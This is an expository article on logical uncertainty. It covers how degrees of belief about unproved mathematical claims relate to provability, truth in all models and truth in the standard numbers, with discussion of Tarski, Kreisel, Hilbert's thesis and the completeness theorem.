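# Logical Uncertainty in Bounded Agents: Provability and Semantic Consequence

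## What is logical uncertainty?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may not know whether a particular twenty-one-digit number is prime, although those rules allow only one answer. The subject belongs to logic, decision theory and epistemology (the theory of knowledge and rational belief). Its central problem is what degrees of belief a bounded agent, meaning a reasoner with limited time, memory and deductive steps, should have in such claims. Much of that problem lies in deciding whether degrees of belief should track the existence of a proof, truth in every structure that fits the axioms, or truth about the actual numbers.

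In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne published the false claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime. According to the PrimePages entry *193707721*, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the number is composite (it has divisors besides 1 and itself), but his method did not reveal the divisors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903. He is said to have silently worked out 2^67 − 1 on one blackboard and multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on another, getting 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 both times, and then sat down.

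Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) describes being nearly sure that a number is composite before having a proof. When a certain table of remainders does not simplify, Cole wrote, there is "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite. He searched the first sixteen million numbers for a divisor of 2^67 − 1, found none, and continued with another method. The smaller factor turned out to be about twelve times larger than that limit. His confidence rested partly on calculations by Lucas, which, as Cole reported them, indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. But 2^89 − 1 is prime, so good evidence of this kind can still support a false conclusion.

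One can put rough numbers on the doubt. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan suggests that before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, roughly the proportion of primes among numbers near N. For 2^67 − 1, that gives about 1 in 46. But every divisor of 2^67 − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 67, a fact Cole used, and this rules out all the small primes as divisors. Allowing for this raises the estimate to roughly 1 in 5, without any new observation of the world.

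That last feature separates logical from empirical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. This may be because an unseen coin toss determined the input, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even and the person hasn't done the calculation. Thinking harder will reveal whether the digit is odd or even, but never how the coin landed.

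### Why the probability axioms leave no room for it

Probability theory is the usual tool for handling doubt, but it fails almost immediately when the doubt is about logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version of the axioms for sentences: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two logically incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Let φ be the claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime, and let A be the conjunction of the finitely many axioms of arithmetic that Cole's multiplication relies on.

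1. The multiplication leads from A to not-φ, so A and φ are logically incompatible, and P(A or φ) = P(A) + P(φ).
2. No probability exceeds 1, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
3. So P(φ) is at most 1 − P(A), and an agent that is certain of A must give φ probability 0.

The negation of φ then gets probability 1, whether or not anyone has carried out the multiplication. The derivation was available in 1644, so Mersenne's confidence and a careful contemporary's estimate of "one in five" both violate the probability axioms. An agent can give φ a positive probability only by doubting A itself. If it is 99 per cent sure of A, it may give φ up to 1 per cent. But this is the wrong kind of doubt, because Mersenne accepted the rules of multiplication.

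Logicians call an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if it meets conditions such as the three Yuan lists: a trivial truth gets probability 1, logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ). A coherent agent that is certain of its axioms must therefore give every theorem probability 1. This is logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent believes every consequence of what it believes. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

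The best-known defence of the axioms does not help. It says that an agent with incoherent beliefs will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose someone in 1900 pays 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 2^67 − 1 is prime. The buyer loses in every possible circumstance because the number is composite. But the seller only needed to know a fact of arithmetic that the buyer didn't, and as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, a standard that faults people for this requires everyone to be omniscient.

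An agent also cannot assign a probability of one half to a logical statement it has not settled and leave the rest of probability theory unchanged. LessWrong's wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to the 10^100th digit of π being odd and 1/2 to its being even. One of these claims is false, and in classical logic a contradiction implies anything, including that the agent will win a billion dollars. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The agent should therefore give a billion-dollar win a probability of at least 1/2 and pay up to $500 million for the bet. The natural solution is to relax the rule about implications, at least for implications the agent has not found yet. The hard part is then deciding what should guide its probabilities in the meantime.

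### Theories, proofs and models

Defining "follows" requires some vocabulary. A first-order language has variables (x, y, z), the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if", "every", "some" and "equals", and a short list of symbols for its subject matter. "First-order" means that "every" and "some" range over individual objects, such as numbers, and never over sets or properties of them. The formula "x is greater than 3" is true or false of the numbers only once x is given a value. "Some x is greater than 3" is called a sentence because it doesn't need a value for x.

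A theory, written T, is a set of sentences that serve as axioms. The theory of groups is a small one. Its language has one operation, written ·, and one named object, e, and it has three axioms:

- for every x, y and z, (x · y) · z = x · (y · z);
- for every x, e · x = x and x · e = x;
- for every x there is a y such that x · y = e and y · x = e.

A proof from T is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom of T, an axiom of logic, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. For example, suppose an object f also satisfies the condition that the second axiom places on e. Then e · f = f, because e leaves everything unchanged, and e · f = e, because f does too. So e = f, and a group has only one such object. When an argument like this is written out in full, a machine can check it line by line without using the meanings of the symbols.

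A structure is a collection of objects together with an interpretation that gives the symbols meaning. A model of T is a structure in which every axiom of T is true. For example, the integers form a model of the group axioms if · means addition and e means 0. The rearrangements of three cards also form a model if · means doing one rearrangement and then another, and e means leaving the cards as they are.

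The sentence "for every x and y, x · y = y · x" says that multiplication commutes. It is true of the whole numbers but false of the cards: starting from ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. Anything the axioms prove is true in every group, so they can neither prove nor refute this sentence, and logicians call it independent of the theory. Asking how probable it is that multiplication commutes, given only the group axioms, is therefore an incomplete question, because it doesn't specify which group is meant.

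The claim about 2^67 − 1 has no such gap. The usual axioms for the natural numbers are those of first-order Peano arithmetic (PA). They give the rules for 0, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and allow proof by induction for any property expressible in PA's language. PA is meant to describe the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model and write N, but it also has other models.

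A degree of belief in φ could therefore answer to any of three things:

- T ⊢ φ, which says that a proof of φ from T exists;
- T ⊨ φ, which says that φ is true in every model of T;
- the truth of φ in N.

Provability is a fact about finite strings of symbols, semantic consequence is a fact about all models of the theory, and truth is a fact about a single intended structure. The sentence "2^67 − 1 is composite" is provable in PA, true in every model of PA, and true in the standard natural numbers. The sentence saying that all elements commute is neither provable from the group axioms nor true in every group, and the same holds for its negation. The third notion has no counterpart in group theory, which has no single intended group.

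### Four levels of arithmetical claim

How much a limited agent can hope to settle by calculation depends on the claim's form. Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers ("every" and "some") and by whether each quantifier has a limit. For example, "some number below 1,000 divides this one" has a limit, unlike "some number passes this test".

| Level | Form | Example | A straightforward search |
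|---|---|---|---|
| Δ0 | Every quantifier has a limit | 2^67 − 1 is prime | Ends with a yes or a no |
| Σ1 | Some number passes a Δ0 check | A given computer program halts | Ends if the claim is true |
| Π1 | Every number passes a Δ0 check | Goldbach's conjecture: every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | Ends if the claim is false |
| Π2 | For every number there is another such that the pair passes a Δ0 check | The twin prime conjecture: above every number there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime | Never ends |

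The halting example is Σ1 because a single number can encode the complete record of a program's run, and checking that record takes finitely many steps. For the twin prime conjecture, finding a pair such as 11 and 13 settles the cases below 11 but leaves infinitely many others open. Failing to find the next pair does not refute the conjecture, because that pair may lie beyond the range searched.

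People still form opinions about claims at the top of this table. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and wondered by how much they should. The conjecture is Π2, but claims about whether it has a proof sit at other levels. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, gives an example of a logically uncertain claim, that the twin prime conjecture has a proof less than a gigabyte long. For a fixed set of axioms, that claim is Δ0, because there are only finitely many files of that size, although no one will ever search them all. Without the size limit, the claim is Σ1. A mathematician could sensibly be 95 per cent sure that the conjecture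 is true, less sure that it has a proof, and less sure still that it has a proof under a gigabyte.

### Who has worked on it, and why an agent cannot wait

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) gave "degrees of belief concerning mathematical theorems" a section of less than a page. But his general approach already suits a reasoner who has not finished reasoning, because he counted a body of beliefs as reasonable if no contradiction emerges from it, and proposed to presume it reasonable until one does. In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out coherence for first-order sentences. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the probability axioms for implications that the agent has yet to prove, and L. J. Savage asked for a theory that would account for the effort of thinking.

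Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when they asked how known facts can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, yet it counted as strong evidence for the theory when Einstein's equations accounted for it. But evidence that a coherent agent is already certain of cannot raise the probability it assigns to anything. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey speculated in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help explain the puzzle. The philosopher David Corfield, in a reply to Yuan, shows how it might with a small calculation. Someone is 50 per cent sure of a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. The person already knew the ring's area, but not that the formula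 gives it. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, their confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent.

In the 2010s the problem became a main topic of agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoners that are themselves parts of the world they reason about. MIRI divided the problem into two requirements. First, a good reasoner should notice logical relations early, so that "this program outputs an odd number" and "it outputs an even number" never get probabilities that sum to more than 1, even before the program has run. Second, it should respect frequencies, giving about 10 per cent to a far-off digit of π being 7. MIRI had a separate method for each requirement, but no single method met both until logical induction.

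An agent could avoid all this by withholding judgement until it had the answer, but waiting would often defeat its purpose. In MIRI's example, an agent has to choose between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular set of data. It could run both to find out which is faster, but by then it would have sorted the data twice and the choice would be useless. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which all of an agent's uncertainty about the future is logical because it knows the exact laws and starting state of its universe but can work out only roughly what they imply.

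How long an agent would have to wait for an answer depends on its resources as well as on the claim. A modern computer can factorise 2^67 − 1 in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's short biography *Frank Nelson Cole*. Cole presented the factors 259 years after Mersenne claimed the number was prime. More speed may not help at all with Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, an agent that checks one even number after another will never settle it.

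## What do Tarski's and Hilbert's theses say?

In *On the Concept of Logical Consequence*, the logician Alfred Tarski (1956) began his account with a theory in which one can prove of each number separately (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it has a certain property, but cannot prove that every number has it. This gap is like the one between checking cases of Goldbach's conjecture and proving it. Tarski thought the general statement plainly followed from the individual ones, in the usual sense of "follows". If so, "follows from" cannot just mean "is derivable by the usual rules".

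One could add a rule that infers a general statement from all its individual instances, but nobody can finish a proof with infinitely many premises. Tarski considered a finite substitute, a rule that permits the general statement once the theory proves an arithmetical statement expressing that each instance has a proof. This works, but it also makes more sentences provable, so one can form another rule of the same kind for the enlarged theory, and then another. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems convinced Tarski that no collection of such rules would be enough.

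### Tarski's definition

Tarski wanted a definition of logical consequence with two features, which Sher describes in *Did Tarski commit “Tarski's fallacy”?* as Tarski's two basic intuitions. The first is necessity, meaning that the premises can never all be true while the conclusion is false. The second is formality, meaning that whether a conclusion follows depends on the form of the sentences and not on their subject matter, so changing the subject matter must not affect whether the conclusion follows.

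The second requirement gives a test, which the argument "2 is less than 3, and 3 is less than 4, so 2 is less than 4" fails. If we replace "is less than" throughout with "is one less than", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. So the original conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises by logic alone. It also needs the premise that whenever x is less than y and y is less than z, x is less than z.

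Every valid argument passes this test, but in a language with few words some invalid arguments pass too. Suppose a language has only two names, "2" and "3", and one predicate, "is prime". The argument "2 is prime, so 3 is prime" passes because every substitution the language allows gives a true conclusion. If we add the name "4", the argument fails, since we can now substitute "4" for "3". But whether one claim follows from another shouldn't depend on how many names the language has.

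Tarski's solution was to vary the objects instead of the words. He replaced each non-logical word with a variable, turning "2 is prime" into "x is a P". A model of the sentence is an assignment of objects to the variables that makes the result true. For example, if "2" stands for 2, "3" stands for 4 and "prime" keeps its meaning, the assignment is a model of "2 is prime" but not of "3 is prime". This works even if the language has no name for 4. A sentence X follows logically from a set of sentences K if and only if every model of K is also a model of X. Tarski's thesis is that this definition captures the intuitive notion of consequence.

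The paper first appeared in 1936, in Polish and German. Stroinska and Hitchcock (2002), in *On the Concept of Following Logically*, translated the Polish text and found more than 400 differences from the German, but the definition is equivalent in both. In the modern version, T ⊨ φ, the domain (the objects that "every" and "some" range over) can change from one model to the next, for example from the integers to the rearrangements of three cards. Tarski does not mention such a change in his definition. In *On tarski on models*, Bays argues against several of Tarski's defenders that Tarski's 1936 notion of a model was not the standard one.

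The definition also needs a list of the words whose meaning stays fixed. Tarski saw that treating "if" or "every" as replaceable would give absurd results, but he knew of no objective basis for a sharp line between logical words and the rest. In the extreme case where every word counts as logical, X follows from K whenever X is true or some sentence in K is false, so "2^67 − 1 is composite" follows from "snow is white".

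This open question affects what a bounded agent should track. Under the modern first-order definition, the step from "0 has the property", "1 has the property" and so on to "everything has the property" is invalid. If one adds an object to the domain that no numeral names and that lacks the property, all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Tarski's original inference is valid only if one also holds the arithmetical vocabulary fixed, so that the domain contains only the ordinary numbers. But then N is the only structure left to consider, and consequence becomes arithmetical truth. The difference between "true in every model" and "true in N" therefore depends partly on which words one is willing to reinterpret.

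### Does the definition match the intuitive notion?

In 1990, the philosopher John Etchemendy argued that Tarski's definition cannot capture both the necessity and the formality of logical consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* presents his argument as a choice between two ways of understanding a model.

On one reading, each model represents a way the world could have been, while words keep their actual meanings. This accounts for the necessity of logical consequence but gives no reason to treat logical words differently from other words. The inference "This is water, so this is H2O" preserves truth in every possible world, but chemists had to discover that water is H2O, which logic alone could not have shown.

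Models can instead be understood as reinterpreting the nonlogical words while the world stays as it is. This accounts for the formality of logical consequence but not its necessity. The sentence "there are at least two things" can be expressed using only logical words ("some", "not" and "equals"), so no reinterpretation can make it false in a world that contains at least two things. It would count as a logical truth because of how many things happen to exist. Modern logicians avoid this result by including models with a single object. But this second understanding doesn't explain why they may, so if the definition then classifies arguments correctly, it seems to do so by luck.

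The philosopher Stewart Shapiro replies by combining the two, so that each model represents a possible world under a reinterpretation of the non-logical words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006) describes a more mathematical reply by Vann McGee. Any structure that could have existed has a copy made only of pure sets, which are built up from the empty set. On the usual view of mathematics, those sets exist whatever the physical world is like, and a structure and its copy make the same sentences true. A survey of the sets that actually exist therefore covers every possible structure. Sher goes further and treats claims about which sets exist as claims about which structures are possible.

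Other philosophers concede that the definition doesn't analyse the meaning of "follows from" but deny that it has to. The standard definition of a computable function is purely arithmetical, although "computable" in ordinary speech is about what someone could do. Few people object to this, because the definition picks out the right functions. Bates (1999) maintains that Tarski's definition fails if Tarski intended a conceptual analysis, and gives reasons to think he did. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* quotes Tarski's warning that any precise definition of so vague an everyday concept will have some arbitrary features.

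Ignacio Jané argues that Tarski meant to define consequence as mathematicians use it when they work from axioms, not an all-purpose notion, and that his definition is fully adequate for that. This seems the most useful reply for the study of logical uncertainty, where the doubt is typically about what some axioms imply. An agent that wants to know whether PA settles a question needs a definition of consequence that sorts arguments correctly, but it doesn't need an analysis of everyday English.

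One reason remains to doubt that it does. Every model is a set, and the collection of all sets is too large to be a set. The definition therefore does not rule out an argument that preserves truth in every model but leads from truth to falsehood when its quantifiers range over all sets.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel removed this last doubt for first-order arguments. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) finds his reasoning in at least four of his works from the 1960s. Kreisel regarded it as a prime example of "informal rigour", his name for the precise analysis of notions that people already use.

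Here, an argument is intuitively valid if no structure, whether or not it is a set, makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Kreisel reasons as follows about arguments in a first-order language.

1. If an argument is derivable in a standard proof system, it is intuitively valid. Each rule preserves truth in any structure, and so does a chain of such rules.
2. If an argument is intuitively valid, its conclusion is true in every model of its premises, because models are structures.
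3. If the conclusion is true in every model of the premises, the argument is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.
4. So the derivable arguments, the intuitively valid ones and the ones that preserve truth in all models are the same arguments.

The informal notion lies between two exact ones, and the theorem in step 3 implies that all three coincide. In particular, if some structure too large to be a set makes the premises of a first-order argument true and its conclusion false, then some set-sized model does too.

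*Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) gives a version that assumes even less, using only models whose domain is the natural numbers. Someone who distrusts large infinite sets can still agree that an argument is invalid if reinterpreting it as being about numbers makes its premises true and its conclusion false. In a language without "equals", every argument that has no such counterexample has a derivation. Languages with "equals" also require finite domains, since "there are at least two things" is true over the natural numbers but false over a single object.

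The dispute is mainly about the informal notion in the middle. The philosopher Hartry Field took Kreisel to have shown that intuitive validity coincides with the technical notion. Smith denies that there is any single intuitive notion to begin with, and on some versions of it the first two steps are false:

- Anyone who thinks that premises must be relevant to a conclusion will call the argument from a contradiction to a billion-dollar win derivable but not valid, and reject step 1.
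- Anyone who calls an argument valid whenever its premises could not be true without its conclusion will accept the step from "water" to "H2O". But a model may interpret the two words differently, so this person must reject step 2.

Kreisel's definition of validity in terms of structures rules out both positions before the argument starts. Smith concludes that the argument determines what falls under a notion that people have already made partly precise along classical lines. This result is smaller than Field's, but it is enough for an agent that accepts classical logic and wants to know what its axioms imply. The method depends on step 3, so it does not carry over to second-order logic, which adds quantifiers over properties and has no complete proof system.

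### Hilbert's thesis

Kreisel's argument applies to reasoning that is already in a first-order language, and mathematicians rarely write in one. Cole listed no axioms and cited no rules of inference when he multiplied his two factors. Provability in PA is a sensible target for an agent's beliefs only if what Cole did is connected in some way to a formal derivation.

Hilbert's thesis, named after the mathematician David Hilbert, supplies one. The logician Jon Barwise introduced the name in 1977, on a suggestion from Martin Davis. According to Kahle (2019), in *Is There a “Hilbert Thesis”?*, Barwise's version has two parts:

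- once mathematicians make all their assumptions explicit, they can state them in first-order logic;
- provability in first-order logic makes precise the informal notion of provability that mathematicians use.

Barwise based the first part on experience, since nobody had found a new notion that obviously belonged to logic but that first-order logic could not handle. He thought the second part followed from the first and the completeness theorem, which guarantees that a derivation exists whenever a first-order conclusion follows from first-order premises.

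Barwise did not recommend writing mathematics this way. One of his examples is groups in which combining any element with itself enough times gives the identity element e. The rearrangements of three cards form such a group, but the integers under addition do not, because adding 1 to itself never gives 0. The language of groups cannot express "enough times" because its quantifiers range over elements of the group, not numbers of repetitions. A first-order version would have to add the natural numbers and axioms for them, and this small piece of algebra would then contain all of first-order number theory.

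Saul Kripke later used the same name for a claim that looks weaker, that mathematicians can state every step of an argument in a first-order language. This thesis is about what one can state rather than what one can prove. Kahle points out that the completeness theorem makes the two nearly equivalent if one may choose axioms to suit each proof. They differ when the axioms stay fixed. For example, the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set of real numbers has a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, is easy to state in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, but ZFC does not prove it.

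Berk (1982), in *Hilbert's Thesis*, places the thesis at the end of a series of increasingly specific claims.

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Leibniz's thesis | Every acceptable mathematical argument is a proof, and one can turn every proof into a formal derivation |
| Frege's thesis | Leibniz's thesis is true, and a single formal language with one set of rules is enough for all proofs |
| Hilbert's thesis | First-order logic is enough |

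Even the first of these is a claim about what mathematicians could write, as Berk shows with a proof from an algebra textbook. The proof includes the remark that a certain case "may be proved by induction". This remark indicates what kind of argument comes next, and is neither an axiom nor a consequence of the preceding lines. The textbook argument is still a proof, but a formal derivation would have to replace the remark with the induction itself.

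Berk warns that none of the three philosophers explicitly endorsed the thesis that bears his name. Kahle found overwhelming evidence that Hilbert believed in formalisation in general. Hilbert wanted to turn every mathematical proposition into a strictly derivable formula in order to show that mathematics was free of contradiction. But Kahle knows of no text that ties Hilbert to first-order logic, and Hilbert's 1928 textbook with Wilhelm Ackermann advocates second-order logic. Nobody knew then that second-order logic has no complete proof system.

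### One system or many

Lev Beklemishev and Albert Visser distinguished two forms of Hilbert's thesis in 2005. In the uniform version, one fixed system, such as ZFC, is enough for every proof. In the non-uniform version, every proof has some suitable system, but different proofs may need different ones. Kahle thinks only the non-uniform version fits Hilbert, who showed little interest in a universal system. Several philosophers have cited Gödel's incompleteness theorems against the thesis, but Kahle replies that their objection works only against the uniform version. Any particular system of the relevant kind leaves some truth unproved, but a mathematician can move to a stronger first-order system that proves it.

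This flexibility is a problem for an agent whose beliefs are meant to track provability, because "φ is provable" has no definite meaning until someone names the axioms. If the uniform version were true, some theory T would cover everything that mathematicians could ever prove, and T ⊢ φ would be the obvious target. Under the non-uniform version, an agent that tracks provability in PA may give a low value to a claim that a mathematician could prove from stronger axioms.

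Kahle also compares the evidence for Hilbert's thesis with that for Church's thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute exactly the functions that a person could calculate by following rules. The case for Church's thesis is stronger in two ways. Logicians arrived at several definitions of computability largely independently and then proved them equivalent, whereas the main proof systems for first-order logic were developed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Alan Turing also broke human calculation down into minimal steps, but no one has done the same for mathematicians' search for a proof. Kahle doesn't expect anyone to, because a formal derivation represents the finished proof and not the search.

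Experience supports Hilbert's thesis at least as well, though. People have been proving theorems for thousands of years, and Kahle knows of no proof that contradicts the non-uniform first-order version.

### Evidence from formalised mathematics

Proof assistants have made it possible to test part of this claim. A mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. Kahle cites the formal verification of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The original proof was so long and relied on so much computation that referees could not fully certify it, which made it a plausible counterexample to the thesis. By 2025, libraries for the proof assistant Lean also covered much of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a growing number of research results.

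All of this is good evidence for Leibniz's thesis, but it supports Hilbert's less directly, because the leading proof assistants do not use first-order logic. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and users can quantify directly over functions and properties. HOL Light, the main system used in the Kepler verification, has a simpler type theory that is a form of higher-order logic.

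A defender of the first-order version can answer that set theory is a first-order theory and can describe the objects of these type theories, if necessary with extra axioms about very large sets. Each machine-checked theorem then has a counterpart derivable in first-order logic. But in 1982 Berk criticised an earlier form of this argument, which inferred Hilbert's thesis from the reduction of mathematics to set theory. Berk found it circular, because the reduction establishes the thesis only for someone who already presupposes it. The translation gives a first-order derivation of the counterpart, but the thesis was supposed to settle, in part, whether that derivation expresses the original proof or only reaches a corresponding result by another route.

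Berk preferred an argument from Lindström's theorem. Roughly, the theorem shows that first-order logic is the only logic with both a completeness theorem and the Löwenheim–Skolem property. A logic has this property if every theory with an infinite model also has one no larger than the set of natural numbers. Anyone with independent reasons to want both features must therefore accept first-order logic. The case for completeness is fairly clear, since without it some consequences of the axioms would have no proof in the system. It is harder to see why a mathematician should want the Löwenheim–Skolem property, because it prevents first-order axioms from fixing the size of an infinite structure they describe.

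A bounded agent may not need to settle this. A program can check derivations mechanically in Lean's type theory, just as it can in PA, and it can list all the theorems of either. The agent could therefore use derivability in a type theory as its standard of proof, as long as it specified the rules and axioms.

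## Does the completeness theorem make the two notions the same?

By the soundness and completeness theorems for first-order logic, a sentence is provable from a theory exactly when it is true in all the theory's models. But an agent that doesn't yet know whether a sentence follows from its axioms can search for a proof, whereas it cannot check every model.

Soundness, the easier theorem, is that if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊨ φ. In every model of T, the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so every line of a proof is true, including the last line, φ.

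Kaye (2014), in *Circularity in Soundness and Completeness*, notes that mathematicians usually apply soundness in reverse. To show that φ has no proof from T, they look for a single model of T in which φ is false, such as the rearrangements of three cards when φ is "multiplication commutes", instead of trying to rule out infinitely many possible proofs. Hilbert used the same method in geometry in the 1890s. In one of his models, the "points" lie inside a fixed circle, and the "lines" are the circle's diameters and certain arcs. His other axioms for the plane hold in this model but the parallel axiom fails, so it has no proof from the others.

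### Building a model out of names

Completeness is the converse: if T ⊨ φ, then T ⊢ φ. Hilbert and Ackermann listed it as an open question in their 1928 textbook, reporting only that their rules had been enough in every application so far. Gödel proved it in his 1929 dissertation and published the proof in 1930. Dean (2020), in *On consistency and existence in mathematics*, quotes Gödel's observation that the theorem is equivalent to the claim that every consistent theory, meaning one that proves no contradiction, has a model. To derive completeness from this claim, suppose φ is true in every model of T. Then T together with not-φ has no model, so it must be inconsistent. Since T and not-φ together prove a contradiction, T proves φ.

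Most textbooks now use a simpler proof that Leon Henkin published in 1949. The proof extends a consistent theory T until it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, then builds a model from the extended theory.

1. For every formula ψ(x), add a new name c and the axiom "if something satisfies ψ, then c does". This cannot create a contradiction, because T contains no claims about c. The new names allow new formulas, so repeat the step for those.
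2. List all the sentences of the enlarged language and go through them in order. Add each one if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise add its negation. Call the result T*. It is consistent, and it contains either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ.
3. Take the names themselves as the objects of the model, counting two names as one object if T* contains the sentence that they are equal. A relation holds between objects whenever T* contains the corresponding sentence.

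A sentence is true in this structure exactly when it belongs to T*. The proof starts with the simplest sentences and then covers longer ones. The new names are needed for sentences of the form "some x satisfies ψ". If T* contains such a sentence, it also contains "c satisfies ψ" for some name c, so the structure has an object that satisfies ψ. Since T* includes T, the structure is a model of T.

The model need not resemble what the theory was meant to describe. The logician Gottlob Frege asked Hilbert whether the consistency of "a is intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent" would prove that such a being exists. Henkin's method produces an object to which the three words apply, but Dean points out that this object is only a name.

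The soundness and completeness theorems together imply that T ⊢ φ holds exactly when T ⊨ φ does. Kreisel's squeezing argument relied on this equivalence. An agent that knows both theorems should be exactly as confident that φ has a proof from T as that φ is true in every model of T.

This match depends on which structures count as models. Kaye imagines a mathematician who accepts only structures whose relations a computer can calculate. Soundness still holds for this mathematician, but completeness fails. N is essentially the only computable model of PA, so the arithmetical sentence expressing PA's consistency is true in every model the mathematician accepts, yet PA does not prove it. Kaye concludes that the completeness theorem shows that the rules of logic fit the structures set theory supplies, but doesn't independently show that these are the right structures. This is no obstacle for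 an agent that accepts ordinary mathematics, but redefining consequence in terms of whatever models an agent can handle can make completeness fail.

### What a search can and cannot confirm

The definition of semantic consequence gives an agent no procedure for finding out whether φ follows from T. If T has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size, and the agent could not finish inspecting even one of them. But the agent can search for a proof by generating every finite string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a proof of φ from T. (If it can list the axioms of T but can't decide whether a given sentence is one, it alternates between listing axioms and checking strings.) By completeness, the search ends if φ follows from T. The theorem thus makes a claim about all models of T equivalent to the Σ1 claim that a finite proof exists.

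If φ doesn't follow from T, the search for a proof never ends. "φ has no proof from T" is a Π1 claim, like Goldbach's conjecture. In 1903, Frege ridiculed the idea that people would notice every contradiction immediately. If they did, he wrote, one could prove Pythagoras's theorem by supposing it false, announcing that this contradicts the axioms of geometry, and stopping there. A logically omniscient agent could do this, but contradictions can be hard for anyone else to find. Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser discovered one in an early system of Alonzo Church's, and according to Dean, its complete derivation takes up 162 printed pages.

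Hilbert and Ackermann had also asked for a procedure that decides whether any first-order sentence is valid, meaning true in every structure. In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists. Turing's proof connects validity with whether a computer program ever halts.

1. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose H could. Then one could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if the prediction is "yes" and halts if it is "no". Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't.
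2. For any program and input, one can mechanically write a first-order sentence of the form "if the machine starts like this and follows these rules, then at some point it halts".
3. If the program halts, this sentence has a proof that follows the run step by step. If it never halts, the endless run is a structure in which the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so by soundness the sentence has no proof.
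4. A test for validity would therefore also be a test for halting, which is impossible.

A program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halt if it finds one. The same translation turns this program into a sentence that is valid if and only if the conjecture is false, so a test for validity would settle the conjecture. Dean notes that this works for every Π1 claim about the natural numbers.

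An agent cannot compute from a sentence's length how far to search before concluding that the sentence has no proof. Suppose every valid sentence of n symbols had a proof of at most b(n) symbols, for some computable function b, however large. The agent could then calculate b(n), check the finitely many strings up to that length, and conclude that the sentence is not valid if none of them is a proof. This would be a general test for validity, and no such test exists. A failed search may be a reason to lower the probability that φ is provable, but there is no general rule for when the agent may lower it to zero.

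Some theories, such as Tarski's axioms for plane geometry, prove or refute every sentence in their language, so an agent that searches for proofs of φ and not-φ at the same time will always find one or the other. The search has no such guarantee in PA, because PA's language can describe the runs of arbitrary programs.

### Finite and infinite countermodels

The agent can also look for a countermodel, a model of T in which φ is false. If T has finitely many axioms, the agent can check the finite structures in order of size. For "multiplication commutes", the search would end at structures with six elements, because every smaller group is commutative and the group formed by the six rearrangements of three cards is not. There are about 10^28 ways to fill in a six-by-six multiplication table, so a practical search would have to skip nearly all of them.

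Some sentences have only infinite countermodels. Suppose "<" satisfies two axioms: if x < y and y < z, then x < z; and for every x there is some y such that x < y. These axioms don't imply that some object is less than itself, because the natural numbers satisfy both and no number is less than itself. But every finite model of the axioms does contain such an object. If we start with any object and keep moving to a greater one, we eventually return to an object we have already visited, and the first axiom then implies that this object is less than itself. A search through finite structures for a countermodel would therefore never end. Hilbert and Paul Bernays used essentially this example in 1934 to show that some consistent axioms have no finite model.

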